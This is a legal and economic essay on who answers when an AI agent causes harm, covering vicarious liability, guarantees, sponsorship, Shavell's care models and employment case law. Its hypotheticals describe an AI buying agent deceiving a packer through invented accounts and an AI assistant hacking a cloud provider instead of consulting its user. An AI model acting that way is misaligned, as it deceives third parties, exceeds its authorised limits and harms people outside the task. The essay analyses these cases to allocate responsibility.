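# Sponsorship, vouching and vicarious liability: who answers when an AI agent causes harm

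## What it means to answer for someone else's conduct

A sponsor is a person or organisation that must answer, in money, standing or duty, for what somebody else does. Employers pay for wrongs that their employees commit at work. Guarantors pay when a debtor doesn't. Firms that hold government security clearances sponsor their staff for access to secrets, and people vouch for newcomers to jobs, clubs and professions. These arrangements developed for people and companies. Lawyers, regulators and AI researchers are now asking whether any of them suits AI agents, software that plans and acts towards a goal with limited human involvement.

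Suppose a food distributor tells an AI agent to buy up to 40 tonnes of strawberries a week from whichever packer is cheapest, and to reserve only fruit it means to buy. One week the AI agent opens accounts under several invented names on a packer's website and reserves all 400 tonnes in the packer's cold store, which keeps other buyers away while the price drops. Then it finds cheaper fruit elsewhere and lets the reservations lapse, by which time the strawberries are too old to sell. The AI agent has stayed within its budget, but the packer has lost $2 million, at $5 a kilogram.

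Three companies supply or use the AI agent. The distributor is its deployer, the organisation that uses it for its own purposes. A software vendor designed the agent, gave it its tools and sold it to the distributor. The vendor built it on a model trained by a third company, the developer. The packer has never dealt with the vendor or the developer, and its website lets any buyer cancel a reservation without charge. Real cases can involve more parties. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), from a working group convened by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists seven kinds of actor, including tool and platform providers.

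### Why the AI agent cannot answer for itself

An AI agent that causes harm cannot be sued, because it lacks legal personality. This is the status that lets human beings and companies own property, owe duties and appear in court. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II*, a note by an American law firm, points out that AI agents cannot pay fines or damages or appear in court. Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI, who wants AI agents to refuse illegal orders, concedes that the law imposes duties only on persons, so telling an AI agent to follow the law is at present a bit like telling a cow to. Some American states have passed statutes denying AI legal personality, including Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* also lists Tennessee.

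A legislature could instead make AI agents legal persons, as the law did with companies. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh for two models of accountability: tie each AI agent to a legally responsible human, or give it personhood along with assets that can satisfy a judgment. Personhood without assets wouldn't help the packer, which could sue the AI agent but collect nothing. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) argues for some form of personhood partly to deal with AI agents for which nobody can find a sponsor, because their owners have died or hidden behind anonymous companies. That is a real problem, but the packer doesn't face it once it has traced the accounts to the distributor, a business with an address and a bank account.

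Some companies have argued that they are not liable because their software acted independently. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes how Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a discount, and the airline then argued, unsuccessfully, that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously. A defendant may still contest causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was at fault. The packer's loss must therefore fall on one of the companies or stay with the packer, depending on the law, a contract or custom.

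### Four kinds of sponsor

Vicarious liability is liability for another's wrong without any fault of one's own, and its most familiar form is an employer's liability for its employees. As Kraakman set out in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (1998), employers in common-law countries are liable for wrongs their employees commit within the scope of their employment, where the employer has the legal right to control their behaviour. If a human buyer had invented those accounts, the packer would have needed to prove that the buyer deceived it in the course of the job. The distributor would then be liable for the whole loss, however well it had trained and supervised the buyer.

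Courts that divide fault by percentages add the employee's share to the employer's own. Suppose a jury assigns 60% of the fault for a $2 million loss to the AI agent, 30% to the distributor's managers and 10% to the packer for letting strangers reserve its entire stock. If the law treats the AI agent like an employee, the distributor pays 90%, or $1.8 million. If the AI agent's share belongs to nobody, the distributor may pay only $600,000, and the packer bears the other $1.4 million. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) raises the concern that whoever absorbs the machine's share of the fault, possibly the victim, will most likely pay for it.

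In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group whose statements do not bind the courts, published a legal statement on harms from AI under English law. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) summarises the statement's reasoning: a party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is itself liable, and an AI tool is not a legal person, so nobody is vicariously liable for what the tool does. An employer can still be liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly. But in the case of the strawberries, no employee did anything in particular, so the employment model does not apply unless a court or a legislature adapts it. Schneier thinks the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. American law has not settled the question.

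A guarantee, by contrast, is voluntary. A surety or guarantor promises in advance to pay if another party fails to perform, usually up to a stated sum and for a fee. Suppose the packer's website had required every automated buyer to carry a $500,000 bond against false reservations. A bonding company would have looked at the distributor's accounts, perhaps asked about its software, and set a price or declined. After the loss, the packer would collect $500,000 without having to sue the distributor first, but would have to seek the other $1.5 million elsewhere. *The Agent Economy* (2026) describes a variant in which the AI agent itself posts cryptocurrency as collateral. This removes the guarantor, but some person or company still has to supply the collateral.

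Sponsored access mainly requires work from the sponsor. A firm that wants an employee to see classified material has to explain why the employee needs it, supervise the employee and report signs of trouble. If the employee leaks secrets anyway, a sponsor that did all this has generally met its duty, while one that neglected it may lose its own clearance or its contract. The distributor could run a similar scheme internally. Its head of purchasing would sign for the AI agent's login, record what the login was for, and read the activity log every day. The head of purchasing ought to notice something like a string of new accounts under invented names. Missing it may cause the head of purchasing to lose the right to deploy software, but the packer would receive no compensation under this scheme.

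Vouching is the loosest of the four. Someone recommends a friend for a job, or proposes a new member of a club, and stakes their own reputation on how that person behaves. Perhaps another distributor told the packer that this AI agent was a reliable customer. After the strawberries rot, the packer gives less weight to that distributor's next recommendation, and others in the trade may hear why. The packer has no sum to collect from the distributor and, in most cases, no legal duty to enforce.

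| | Vicarious liability | Guarantee | Sponsored access | Vouching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the sponsor? | The law, by a general rule that applies after the harm | The guarantor volunteers, and the party who wants protection accepts or refuses | The sponsor applies, and whoever controls access accepts or refuses | The person who vouches |
| What triggers the duty? | A wrong by the sponsored party in the course of the work | A failure to perform what the guarantee covers | The grant of access; the duty lasts as long as the access | The recommendation; the cost comes if the newcomer behaves badly |
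| What does the sponsor lose? | Damages for the whole harm | The promised sum, less anything it recovers | Its own access, contract or post | Reputation, sometimes membership or privileges |
| Is there a cap? | None, short of bankruptcy | Usually the stated sum | Usually no payment to the victim at all | No payment |
| What power does the sponsor have? | To hire, instruct, watch, discipline and dismiss | To refuse, set a price and demand security; little daily control | To limit, supervise and withdraw access | To decline to vouch; little afterwards |

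Of these parties, employers have both the greatest liability and the most control. A guarantor has little control over daily conduct and compensates by choosing whom to back. The models are also easy to combine. For example, the packer could require a bond and a recommendation from every automated buyer, and still sue the distributor for any loss the bond didn't cover.

### Fault, strict liability and recourse

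The distributor may owe the packer money without being anyone's sponsor. If the AI agent had bought the 400 tonnes in the distributor's name, the packer would claim the price under a contract, and the dispute would be over whether the agent had authority to buy. Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) distinguishes actual authority, which the principal gave, from apparent authority, where the principal's words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe that the authority exists. A company that gives software its purchasing credentials may therefore be bound by purchases it forbade. The packer has no such contract claim over reservations that anyone can cancel for free.

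The packer could instead allege negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. It would have to show that the distributor owed it a duty of care, failed to meet the required standard, and so caused a foreseeable kind of loss. English courts are also reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss unless the two sides had some special relationship, and that rule may apply to a packer whose fruit rotted because it had no buyer.

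The Singapore group worked through a similar case. Alice tells her AI assistant to book a class that opens at midnight, and to ask her before taking any high-impact step. The cloud service that stores her details is down for maintenance. The assistant writes in its reasoning that it ought to consult her, but she is asleep and the class may fill up, so it hacks the cloud provider, exposing other customers' data. The group found that the victims would have trouble at nearly every stage of a negligence claim: whether the companies owed strangers a duty, what reasonable safeguards would have been, whether anyone could prove the cause, and whether hacking was a foreseeable result of using a booking assistant. It also accepted that the harm could have happened even if everyone in the chain had taken reasonable care.

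The UK taskforce was more optimistic. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes its view that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harms from an AI system's autonomous acts, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. But that exception covers the very cases that make AI agents worrying. A distributor might well foresee that its AI agent would buy too much fruit. It is much less clear that it should have foreseen the agent inventing customers, though each year of published incidents makes it harder to claim that such acts were unforeseeable.

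Strict liability is liability for harm without proof of fault. Under it, the packer would have to show that the AI agent caused the loss, and the distributor's precautions would be no defence. People often confuse this with vicarious liability, which makes an employer liable without fault of its own but still requires that somebody, usually the employee, did wrong. The Singapore group split over strict liability for AI agents. Some members liked it because victims would no longer have to find a fault in an agent's training, design or deployment. Others feared that firms would face open-ended liability, and that the rule would treat a firm with good safeguards the same as a firm with none. English law mostly lacks such a rule for standalone software. If nobody is at fault, "the risk of harm lies where it falls", in the taskforce's words, so the packer bears the loss.

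The party that pays first may not bear the final loss. Recourse is the sponsor's right to recover what it paid from whoever was at fault. The Singapore group discussed a proposal to name a single company, chosen for its wealth or its closeness to the events, to compensate the victim at once and then seek contributions from the others. If the distributor paid the packer $2 million and then proved that the vendor had never tested for false accounts, it might recover $1.2 million, or it might recover very little. The group expected companies with more bargaining power to use their contract terms to push liability downstream. If the vendor's licence caps its liability at a year's fees of $60,000, that is the most the distributor can recover from it.

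### What a sponsor is for

People who call for someone to "be responsible" for AI agents may want any of four things. Compensation covers the victim's losses. Deterrence gives someone a reason to prevent the harm. Screening keeps unreliable parties out, and traceability lets an outsider find out who is behind an action. An arrangement that does one of these well may barely do another.

Payment systems can make an AI agent's purchases traceable without settling who covers a loss. Google's Agent Payments Protocol keeps signed records of what a user asked for and approved, but according to Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), it doesn't help when the agent buys something the user didn't approve. Wagman's *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (2026) adds that a signature cannot prove the agent understood its instructions, and that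 no rule yet decides who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its mandate while staying within its spending limit. Banks may have even less information. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports on a conference panel about banks that can see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. The packer has the most basic version of the problem, because the names on its reservations don't belong to anyone.

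Liability can also compensate a victim without deterring anyone. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that where a human could not practicably have prevented the harm, making that human pay deters nothing and may look merely performative. This seems right about the incentive to take care, but too strong as a general claim. Kraakman points out that a firm with no control over how careful its employees are will still do less of a risky activity if it has to pay for the accidents. Similarly, a distributor that can't stop its AI agent from inventing customers can stop using the agent and go back to buying strawberries by telephone. Even if the payment deterred nothing, the packer would still get its $2 million.

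Vouching mostly helps to screen out untrustworthy people. A bond does this too, if the bonding company checks applicants carefully, and it also compensates victims up to its limit. Sponsored access screens people, deters misconduct and leaves a record of who asked for what, but it usually pays the victim nothing. Anyone proposing a sponsor for AI agents should therefore specify which of these functions the sponsor would serve.

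Whether a company can act as a sponsor depends on four things: whether it can select or at least refuse the sponsored party, monitor that party's conduct in time to act, restrain it, and pay for the harm it causes. In Kraakman's survey of the economics, which focuses on the last three, the case for making an employer pay is strongest where the employee could never cover the damage and the employer can monitor the work and afford the bill. Where a sponsor cannot monitor, liability is unlikely to reduce accidents and may increase them, because the person who could have been careful has less reason to be.

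The distributor does reasonably well on the first three. It chose the vendor's product over others, it has the activity log, and it could have blocked the AI agent from opening accounts. Only the developer can retrain the model, and the developer has never heard of the packer. Whether the distributor can pay is harder to predict. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause, and food distributors have thin margins. If this distributor has $300,000 in the bank and no insurance, the packer will recover only a fraction of its loss from the distributor under any liability rule.

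## How a sponsor's liability produces care

A company that expects to pay for losses has a reason to prevent them, so making the distributor liable ought to make its AI agent safer. The standard economic account of sponsors supports roughly this conclusion, but only under conditions that many sponsors don't meet. That account comes mainly from three works of the 1980s: Lewis Kornhauser's 1982 article on enterprise and personal liability, Sykes's *The Economics of Vicarious Liability* (1984), and Steven Shavell's 1987 book on accident law. Its starting question is why, if a sponsor and the party it sponsors can make any contract they like, it should matter which of them the law holds liable.

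### Why it might not matter who is liable

Suppose the distributor buys strawberries through a freelance human buyer instead of software. Each month there is a 1% chance that she makes false reservations that cost a packer $2 million, an average of $20,000 a month. If the law makes only the buyer liable, and she is rich enough to pay, she will want about $20,000 a month on top of her normal fee. If the law makes the distributor liable instead, they can reach the same position by agreeing that she will reimburse whatever the distributor pays. The buyer has the same reason to be careful under either rule, and the packer gets its money.

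Sykes shows that this argument holds only if the buyer can pay any conceivable judgment in full and the contract is cheap to negotiate and enforce. But as Rasmusen (2004) points out in *Agency Law and Contract Formation*, the sponsored party usually can't pay, because it is too poor, has fled or has put its assets out of reach.

If the buyer owns only $50,000, a court can take no more than that, so her liability costs her an average of $500 a month, and she adds only that much to her fee. Packers bear the other $19,500. The distributor and the buyer are together better off by that amount, but they lose this gain if the law makes the distributor liable too, because the packer can then collect the full $2 million. No contract between the distributor and the buyer can undo that. Sykes notes that where only the sponsored party is liable, a business may prefer to hire people who can't pay damages.

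Contracts also cost money to enforce. Sykes cites evidence that employers very rarely use their right to recover damages from the employee at fault, since a lawsuit can easily cost more than the employee owns. The loss therefore tends to stay with the party the law first holds liable.

With an AI agent, which owns nothing, packers bear the whole $20,000 a month unless some company has to answer for it.

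### What the distributor will spend on checks

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how much care a party takes when it might cause more harm than it can pay for. Let h be the harm, x the spending on care, and p(x) the probability of harm, which falls as x rises. For everyone taken together, the best level of care is the one that minimises

x + p(x) · h

This is the cost of the precautions plus the average harm that remains. But a liable party with assets of A can't lose more than A, whatever the court awards. It will choose the level of care that minimises

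x + p(x) · min(A, h)

where min(A, h) is whichever of the two is smaller. If the party owns at least h, the two formulas are identical, and it spends the right amount on care out of self-interest. If it owns less, it stops too early. The last dollar of care is worth spending as long as it reduces average harm by more than a dollar, but the party counts only the harm it would have to pay for. In Shavell's example, somebody with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like a liability of $30,000.

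In the distributor example, the AI agent has a 1% chance each month of causing a $2 million loss, which is an average harm of $20,000 a month. For $10,000 a month, the distributor could have an employee approve new accounts and large reservations, and could regularly test the agent on a copy of a packer's website. If these checks reduced the monthly chance to 0.2%, the average harm would fall to $4,000 a month. The total cost, including the checks, would be $14,000, so the checks would be worth having because they would save an average of $6,000 a month.

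If the distributor isn't liable, the checks cost it $10,000 and skipping them costs it nothing, so it skips them. If it is liable for all harm and can pay, its total cost is $14,000 with the checks and $20,000 without them, so it buys them.

The distributor also has to decide whether to use the AI agent at all. Suppose the agent earns it $12,000 a month more than buying by telephone would. A fully liable distributor would pay $14,000 a month to use the agent, so it would go back to the telephone. That is also the best choice for everyone taken together, because the agent costs more than it brings in even with all the worthwhile checks in place. If the agent earned $15,000 more, the distributor would use it with those checks, and everyone together would be $1,000 a month better off.

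These decisions concern care, which is how safely somebody does something, and activity level, which is how much of it they do. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) shows that strict liability leads to the right level of both, provided the liable party can pay and is the only one who can affect the risk. A negligence rule leads to the right level of care but too much activity. If a court would treat the $10,000 checks as reasonable care, a distributor that buys them is not negligent and pays nothing when the AI agent still goes wrong. It spends $10,000 and earns $12,000, so it keeps the AI agent running, while packers lose an average of $4,000 a month. The distributor and packers together are $2,000 worse off than if the distributor had used the telephone.

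Strict liability is also easier for courts to apply. They have to measure the loss, but they don't have to work out which precautions were worth their cost, as they would under negligence. That is hard for a kind of software that has been on the market for only a year. Somebody still has to estimate the risk, though, and strict liability leaves that to the distributor. If the distributor wrongly believes that the chance of a false reservation is 0.2% a month even without checks, it expects to pay $4,000 and won't spend $10,000 on checks, even though it is strictly liable.

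The packer's own precautions may change the answer. Suppose that asking for a refundable deposit would cost the packer $1,000 a month in lost business and cut the chance of a false reservation from 1% to 0.1%. The total cost would fall to $3,000 a month, far less than with the distributor's checks, and an AI agent that earns $12,000 would be well worth using. But a packer that expects full compensation has no reason to ask for deposits. The usual legal remedy is to deny compensation to a careless victim, which in Shavell's model gives both sides the right incentive to take care. Rasmusen studies a related problem, in which a buyer places an order that the employer has forbidden, and thinks courts should ask which party could have avoided the mistake more cheaply. The employer can select, train and monitor the buyer, but only the seller is there when the order arrives and may notice that something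 is wrong.

A victim who knows the risk can also charge for it. Sykes argues that the choice of liability rule matters much less when customers and suppliers are well informed, because they will demand better terms from a business whose staff are careless or can't pay damages. The packer could do this if it knew it was dealing with an unchecked AI agent, but as far as it can tell, it has several new human customers.

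### Sponsors who cannot pay or whom nobody traces

The solvent distributor bought the checks because it could control what the AI agent did, had the money to pay for the harm, and expected the packer to trace the loss to it. The argument that liability produces care fails if any of these conditions is missing.

Suppose the distributor has only $1 million. Without checks, it expects to pay 1% of that, or $10,000 a month. With checks, it expects to pay 0.2%, or $2,000, plus $10,000 for the checks themselves, so it doesn't buy them. It also doesn't go back to the telephone, because the AI agent earns $12,000 a month and costs it only $10,000. The distributor makes $2,000 a month, while packers lose an average of $20,000, half of which they never recover. Under strict liability, the distributor needs more than $1.25 million in assets before the checks are worth buying, and the distributor with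 $300,000 has far less than that.

Shavell found that negligence does somewhat better here. A strictly liable distributor with $1.1 million expects to pay $11,000 a month without checks and $12,200 with them, including the $10,000 they cost, so it doesn't buy them. If it is liable only for negligence, buying the checks frees it from liability, so it pays $10,000 for them to avoid an expected $11,000 in damages. Negligence therefore persuades some poorer companies to take care when strict liability would not, but it also lets companies run AI agents that aren't worth their risk. It still has no effect on a distributor with $300,000, which would rather risk an average of $3,000 a month than spend $10,000. Poorer companies also have little reason to insure themselves. If the distributor with $1 million bought $2 million of cover, half of the premium would pay for losses that it would otherwise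 have left to the packer.

Now suppose the distributor has plenty of money, but packers trace false accounts to it only half of the time. It again expects to pay $1 million per incident on average, so its expected costs are the same as those of the distributor with $1 million, at $10,000 without checks and $12,000 with them. It therefore uses the AI agent without checking it. This problem is likely to be common with AI agents that misbehave in this way, because the invented names that let the agent reserve 400 tonnes also hide who sent it.

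| Situation | Average monthly cost to the distributor without checks | With checks | What it does if the AI agent earns $12,000 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is liable | $0 | $10,000 | Uses it without checks |
| Strict liability, can pay in full | $20,000 | $14,000 | Doesn't use it |
| Negligence, can pay in full | $20,000 | $10,000 | Uses it with checks |
| Strict liability, assets of $1 million | $10,000 | $12,000 | Uses it without checks |
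| Strict liability, assets of $300,000 | $3,000 | $10,600 | Uses it without checks |
| Strict liability, can pay in full, half of incidents traced | $10,000 | $12,000 | Uses it without checks |

Shavell's remedy for untraced harm is to raise the damages. If a party pays for only a fraction q of the harm it causes, courts should award the harm divided by q. With half of incidents traced, the distributor would owe $4 million each time a packer traced one to it, and its average costs would go back to $20,000 without checks and $14,000 with them. This works only if the distributor has $4 million and courts have a good idea of how many incidents go untraced. If packers in fact trace every incident, doubling the damages raises the cost of a well-checked AI agent to $18,000 a month. A distributor whose AI agent earns $16,000 a month would then stop using it, even though it earns $2,000 more than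 the $14,000 it actually costs.

### When the sponsor cannot watch

The distributor in these examples could decide on its own to check its AI agent. Sponsors of people often have to persuade someone else to take care, and Sykes found that the value of making sponsors liable depends heavily on what they can observe.

Suppose the distributor can easily check whether its freelance buyer is following the rules. It tells her to follow them and refuses to pay her if she doesn't. Because it is sure to notice, a fairly small threat is enough, even though she has no savings to cover a judgment. Making the distributor liable works very well in this case, because it then takes the full harm into account and has the means to act on it.

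If the distributor sees nothing except packers' complaints, it can only reward the buyer for months without a complaint or punish her after one. Punishing her adds no deterrent if a court would already take everything she has. Making the distributor liable could also make her less careful. Suppose she has savings of $40,000 and a fee of $20,000, and would lose both after a false reservation. If double-checking her orders cuts the chance of that from 1% to 0.2%, it is worth 0.8% of $60,000 to her, or $480. The extra work takes $460 worth of her time, so she does it. Then the law makes the distributor liable as well. Buyers are now more expensive to employ, so the distributor offers her only $15,000. Double-checking is then worth only $440 to her, so she stops, and a $2 million loss becomes five times as likely.

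Sykes and Kornhauser disagreed about whether this would happen. Kornhauser argued that if the distributor could hire the buyer for $15,000, it would have paid her that all along. Sykes replied that some workers earn more than the least they would accept, because they have rare skills or a strong union, and that a sponsor with a new liability may bargain away some of the excess. But he thought the effect was "probably minimal". A liable sponsor can pay bonuses for good results, which a court can't do, or hire people with more to lose. If it expects to employ the buyer for years, it can threaten to dismiss her, which puts at risk future income that bankruptcy law would protect from her creditors. If the buyer does take less care, a reduction in risky buying is likely to make up for it.

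The problem is more serious when the sponsored party could have paid. Suppose the buyer has $3 million and is careful because she would have to cover any loss herself. If packers start collecting from the distributor, and recovering the money from her is too expensive to be worthwhile, she has little reason left to be careful. If the distributor also can't observe her, nothing replaces that reason, and Sykes accepts that vicarious liability can then be "highly inefficient". This case seems more relevant to AI agents, because some of the companies behind them are very rich. A wealthy vendor whose customers always pay for its software's mistakes is in the same position as this buyer.

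### What changes when the sponsored party is software

An AI agent has no wages to cut and no savings to lose, so making the distributor liable can't weaken the agent's incentives in the way that Sykes feared for human workers. The two also can't bargain over who bears a loss, so the puzzle about contracts doesn't arise between them. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, notes that the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". The economics is simplest on that view, because the distributor is a company that runs a risky machine and Shavell's formula applies to it directly.

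However, the distributor loses the usual ways of motivating a worker. Kolt doubts that financial rewards would change how an AI agent pursues its goals, and finds it unclear how anyone could fine an agent or impose a social sanction on it. The distributor has to change the software or limit what it can do.

The distributor has some advantages that no employer of human beings has. It can run the AI agent a thousand times on a copy of the packer's website before letting it use the real one. Blocking the agent from opening accounts would have prevented the loss even if nobody had guessed that it might invent customers. Kornhauser's analysis, as Kraakman summarises it, adds that a firm can find out which of its many workers caused the harm, while an outsider may be unable to. The same is true of a distributor that runs several AI agents and keeps good logs.

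Software only partly fits the case in which the sponsor can easily observe conduct, because recording what an AI agent does is much easier than understanding it in time. Kolt warns that ordinary monitoring may fail when AI agents act very fast, at very large scale, or in ways that people don't expect. If the AI agent reserves 400 tonnes on Monday and somebody reads the log on Friday, the distributor learns of the reservation too late to prevent it. Firm limits avoid this problem, but they can reduce income. An AI agent that can't open accounts can't buy from a new packer with lower prices, so it earns less than $12,000 a month. That lost income belongs in x, along with the cost of the checks.

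Software may also make it harder for the sponsor to pay. One reason Sykes gives for putting losses on employers is that an employer with many workers can spread the risk, since their mistakes are unlikely to come all at once. But copies of the same AI agent could easily make the same mistake in the same week, so a company that could pay for one agent's mistake may be judgment-proof when all its agents make it. For example, a distributor with $5 million can cover one $2 million loss. If it runs copies of the agent at twenty packers and a bad update causes the same loss at each, the harm is $40 million and each packer gets at most $250,000.

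The puzzle about contracts also applies to the distributor, the vendor and the developer, because they can bargain with one another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on Shavell's 1987 book to argue that when several parties could each reduce the harm, exempting one of them from liability encourages that party to spend too little on prevention. Splitting the liability doesn't solve this. If the vendor and the distributor each pay half the damages, a $10,000 test that would reduce average harm by $16,000 saves the vendor only $8,000, so the vendor won't run it unless the distributor contributes. Shavell shows that a negligence rule can do better than strict liability when such parties act independently, because if only one party is careless, it pays for the whole loss.

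*How to Count AIs* proposes to make AI agents respond to liability directly. Human owners would set up companies run by AI agents, each with its own money and computing power. The agents need these resources to pursue their goals, so the prospect of paying damages should lead them to take precautions, even where no human could have prevented the harm. Whether they would is an empirical question, and Kolt's doubts about incentives apply to it. If they do, Shavell's formula also applies, with A as the company's assets. An AI-run company with $300,000 would treat the packer's $2 million loss as a $300,000 loss. Its owners would therefore have a reason to keep its assets low, the same reason the distributor has for hiring a buyer without savings.

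## Employers' liability for employees, and its fit to AI agents

Lawyers often call an employer's liability for its employees *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the superior answer". If a human buyer had invented the accounts, the packer could rely on this rule by showing that the distributor employed her, that she committed a tort (a civil wrong such as negligence or deceit), and that the tort was closely enough linked to her job. She and the distributor would then be jointly liable, and the distributor could try to recover what it paid from her. Courts developed these requirements for people, and an AI agent meets some of them much more easily than others.

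### Who counts as an employee

The traditional test is control over how the work gets done. An employer may tell an employee which suppliers to call and what to say to them. Someone who hires an independent contractor pays for a result, leaves the methods to the contractor, and is generally not liable for the contractor's torts. If the distributor hires a haulage firm to collect its strawberries and a lorry hits a cyclist, the cyclist has to sue the haulage firm.

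English courts have extended this step since 2001, mainly to deal with claims for the sexual abuse of children. The UK Supreme Court's *Trustees of the Barry Congregation of Jehovah's Witnesses v BXB* (2023) is the leading summary of the result and sets out a two-stage test. A court first asks whether the relationship was one of employment or "akin to employment", and then whether the wrong was closely enough connected with that relationship. At the first stage it may consider whether the worker is paid, how integral the work is to the organisation, how far the organisation controls and benefits from it, how appointment and dismissal work, and whether the worker fits into a hierarchy.

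The case concerned an elder who had raped a member of his congregation in Wales. He was unpaid, but the court found the relationship akin to employment because the organisation assigned his duties, could remove him, and pursued its own aims through his work. The rule does not cover true contractors. In 2020 the same court had held that Barclays Bank was not vicariously liable for a doctor who carried out medical examinations for it, because he was an independent contractor.

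*Vicarious Liability Hits a Dead End Down Under* (Oxford Faculty of Law blogs, 2025) lists Canada, New Zealand, Ireland and Singapore among the countries that accept the wider test. Australia's High Court rejected it in *Bird v DP (a pseudonym)* (2024), in which a man sued a Catholic diocese because a priest had sexually abused him when he was five. The trial judge found that the bishop had at least as much control over the priest as an employer would, and awarded the man A$230,000. The High Court overturned the award because the priest was not an employee, and it saw "no solid foundation" for expanding the doctrine.

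The judgment also distinguishes three kinds of liability that lawyers have tended to call vicarious. In agency, the law treats one party's act as the act of whoever authorised it. A non-delegable duty, such as a hospital owes its patients, is a duty to ensure that others take care, and whoever breaches it is directly liable. Only true vicarious liability treats the act as the worker's and passes the worker's liability to the employer. The difference matters a great deal for software, because software can act but can't incur any liability that would pass to an employer.

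### When the wrong belongs to the job

In English law, an employer is liable for an employee's wrong only if it is so closely connected with what the employee was authorised to do that a court can fairly treat it as part of the job. It isn't enough that the wrong would never have happened without the job. An internal auditor at the supermarket chain Morrisons, whose task was to pass payroll data to the company's external auditors, also published the data online in revenge for disciplinary proceedings. Morrisons was not liable to the staff whose data he leaked. The claim against the Jehovah's Witnesses failed at this stage too. The elder had attacked the woman at his own home, after their families had become close friends, and the UK Supreme Court found the link with his role too weak.

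An employer usually can't escape liability by having forbidden the act. For most of the last century, English courts asked whether the employee had done an authorised thing in an unauthorised way. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver pulled across the road to block a rival's bus and overturned it. The company had given its drivers written orders not to obstruct other buses, but it was still liable because the driver was doing his job, even though he did it badly.

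American courts give more weight to the employee's purpose. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an act falls outside the scope of employment when it is part of "an independent course of conduct" that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. Judges traditionally call a small departure from the job a detour and a large one a frolic. A delivery driver who goes two streets out of the way for a sandwich is on a detour, and the employer is still liable if the driver causes an accident. Taking the van to the seaside for the weekend is a frolic, for which the driver alone is liable.

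Sykes (1988), in *The Boundaries of Vicarious Liability*, gives the economic reading of this limit. He treats a wrong as a cost of the business if it would have been less likely had the business not existed. Suppose the distributor's human buyer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of injuring someone in a weekend fight, whoever she works for. Making the distributor pay for the fight would raise the price of strawberries, even though the injury isn't a cost of selling them. But she can make false reservations only because her job is buying fruit, so the losses from those are a cost of the business. Sykes concludes that the case law often fits this analysis, though courts sometimes rely on factors unrelated to it.

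Once the packer has proved all this, it can collect the full $2 million from the buyer, the distributor, or partly from each, but no more than $2 million in total. The distributor may then try to recover what it paid from the buyer. In *Lister v Romford Ice and Cold Storage* (1957), a lorry driver had run over his own father, who worked for the same firm. The firm's insurers paid the father and then successfully claimed the money from the son, in the firm's name. The result was so unpopular that British insurers agreed among themselves to stop bringing such claims unless there was collusion or wilful misconduct.

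### Software has no duty to breach

An AI agent's relationship with the distributor has many of the features that make a relationship akin to employment. The agent's work is integral to the distributor's purchasing, the distributor benefits from it, and the distributor can change the agent's instructions or switch it off at any time. The agent also fits into a hierarchy under the head of purchasing. Its lack of pay need not rule out such a relationship, since the elder was also unpaid. The vendor might count as a second employer if it hosts the agent and controls its behaviour day to day, since English law allows two organisations to be vicariously liable for the same wrongdoer.

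The claim fails at the next step because, as the UK taskforce said, an AI agent has no liability of its own to pass on. The UK Supreme Court explains that vicarious liability rests on a duty that the employee owed and broke. Software owes nobody a duty, however much it resembles an employee. The American view of programs as instruments leads to a similar result, since an instrument such as the distributor's spreadsheet cannot be careless, even if an error in it doubles an order.

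The packer could rely on agency law, which attributes acts to the company and so doesn't need the software to be liable. In a 1931 Australian case, discussed by the High Court of Australia in *Bird*, an insurance company had to pay for slanders by a self-employed canvasser who was soliciting business in its name, even though his contract forbade him to disparage competitors. Opening accounts and making reservations also brings a company into legal relations with others, so the packer could argue that the false reservations were the distributor's own. But the canvasser openly represented his company, while the AI agent used invented names. Deceit also requires somebody to know that a statement is false. If the law attributes only the AI agent's acts to the distributor, the distributor has made a false statement, but its managers all believed that the software was working properly.

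Non-delegable duties may help some victims more. K&L Gates' *AA v The Trustees of the Roman Catholic Church* (2026) reports a later Australian decision that an institution can breach such a duty through the intentional wrong of someone who isn't its employee. The harm must be reasonably foreseeable, and the institution must have assumed responsibility for the victim's safety. By analogy, a storage company that took charge of the packer's fruit and let an AI agent run the refrigeration might owe a duty to ensure that care was taken, whoever or whatever did the work. The distributor probably owes no such duty, because it never took charge of the fruit.

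### By what standard is an AI agent careless?

A legislature could supply the missing duty by telling courts to treat an AI agent as if it were a person who owed one. Courts would then have to decide whether the agent's conduct was careless, and what standard to judge it by.

One possible standard is the reasonable person. A court would ask what a sensible human buyer would have done with the same instructions and information. This works well for the strawberries, because human buyers do the same job, and none could defend reserving ten weeks' supply under false names. It works less well where the AI agent does something no human does, or produces an answer without reasoning a court could assess. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a model may produce a medical diagnosis with no intelligible deliberation behind it. It then makes little sense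 to ask whether the model deliberated carelessly.

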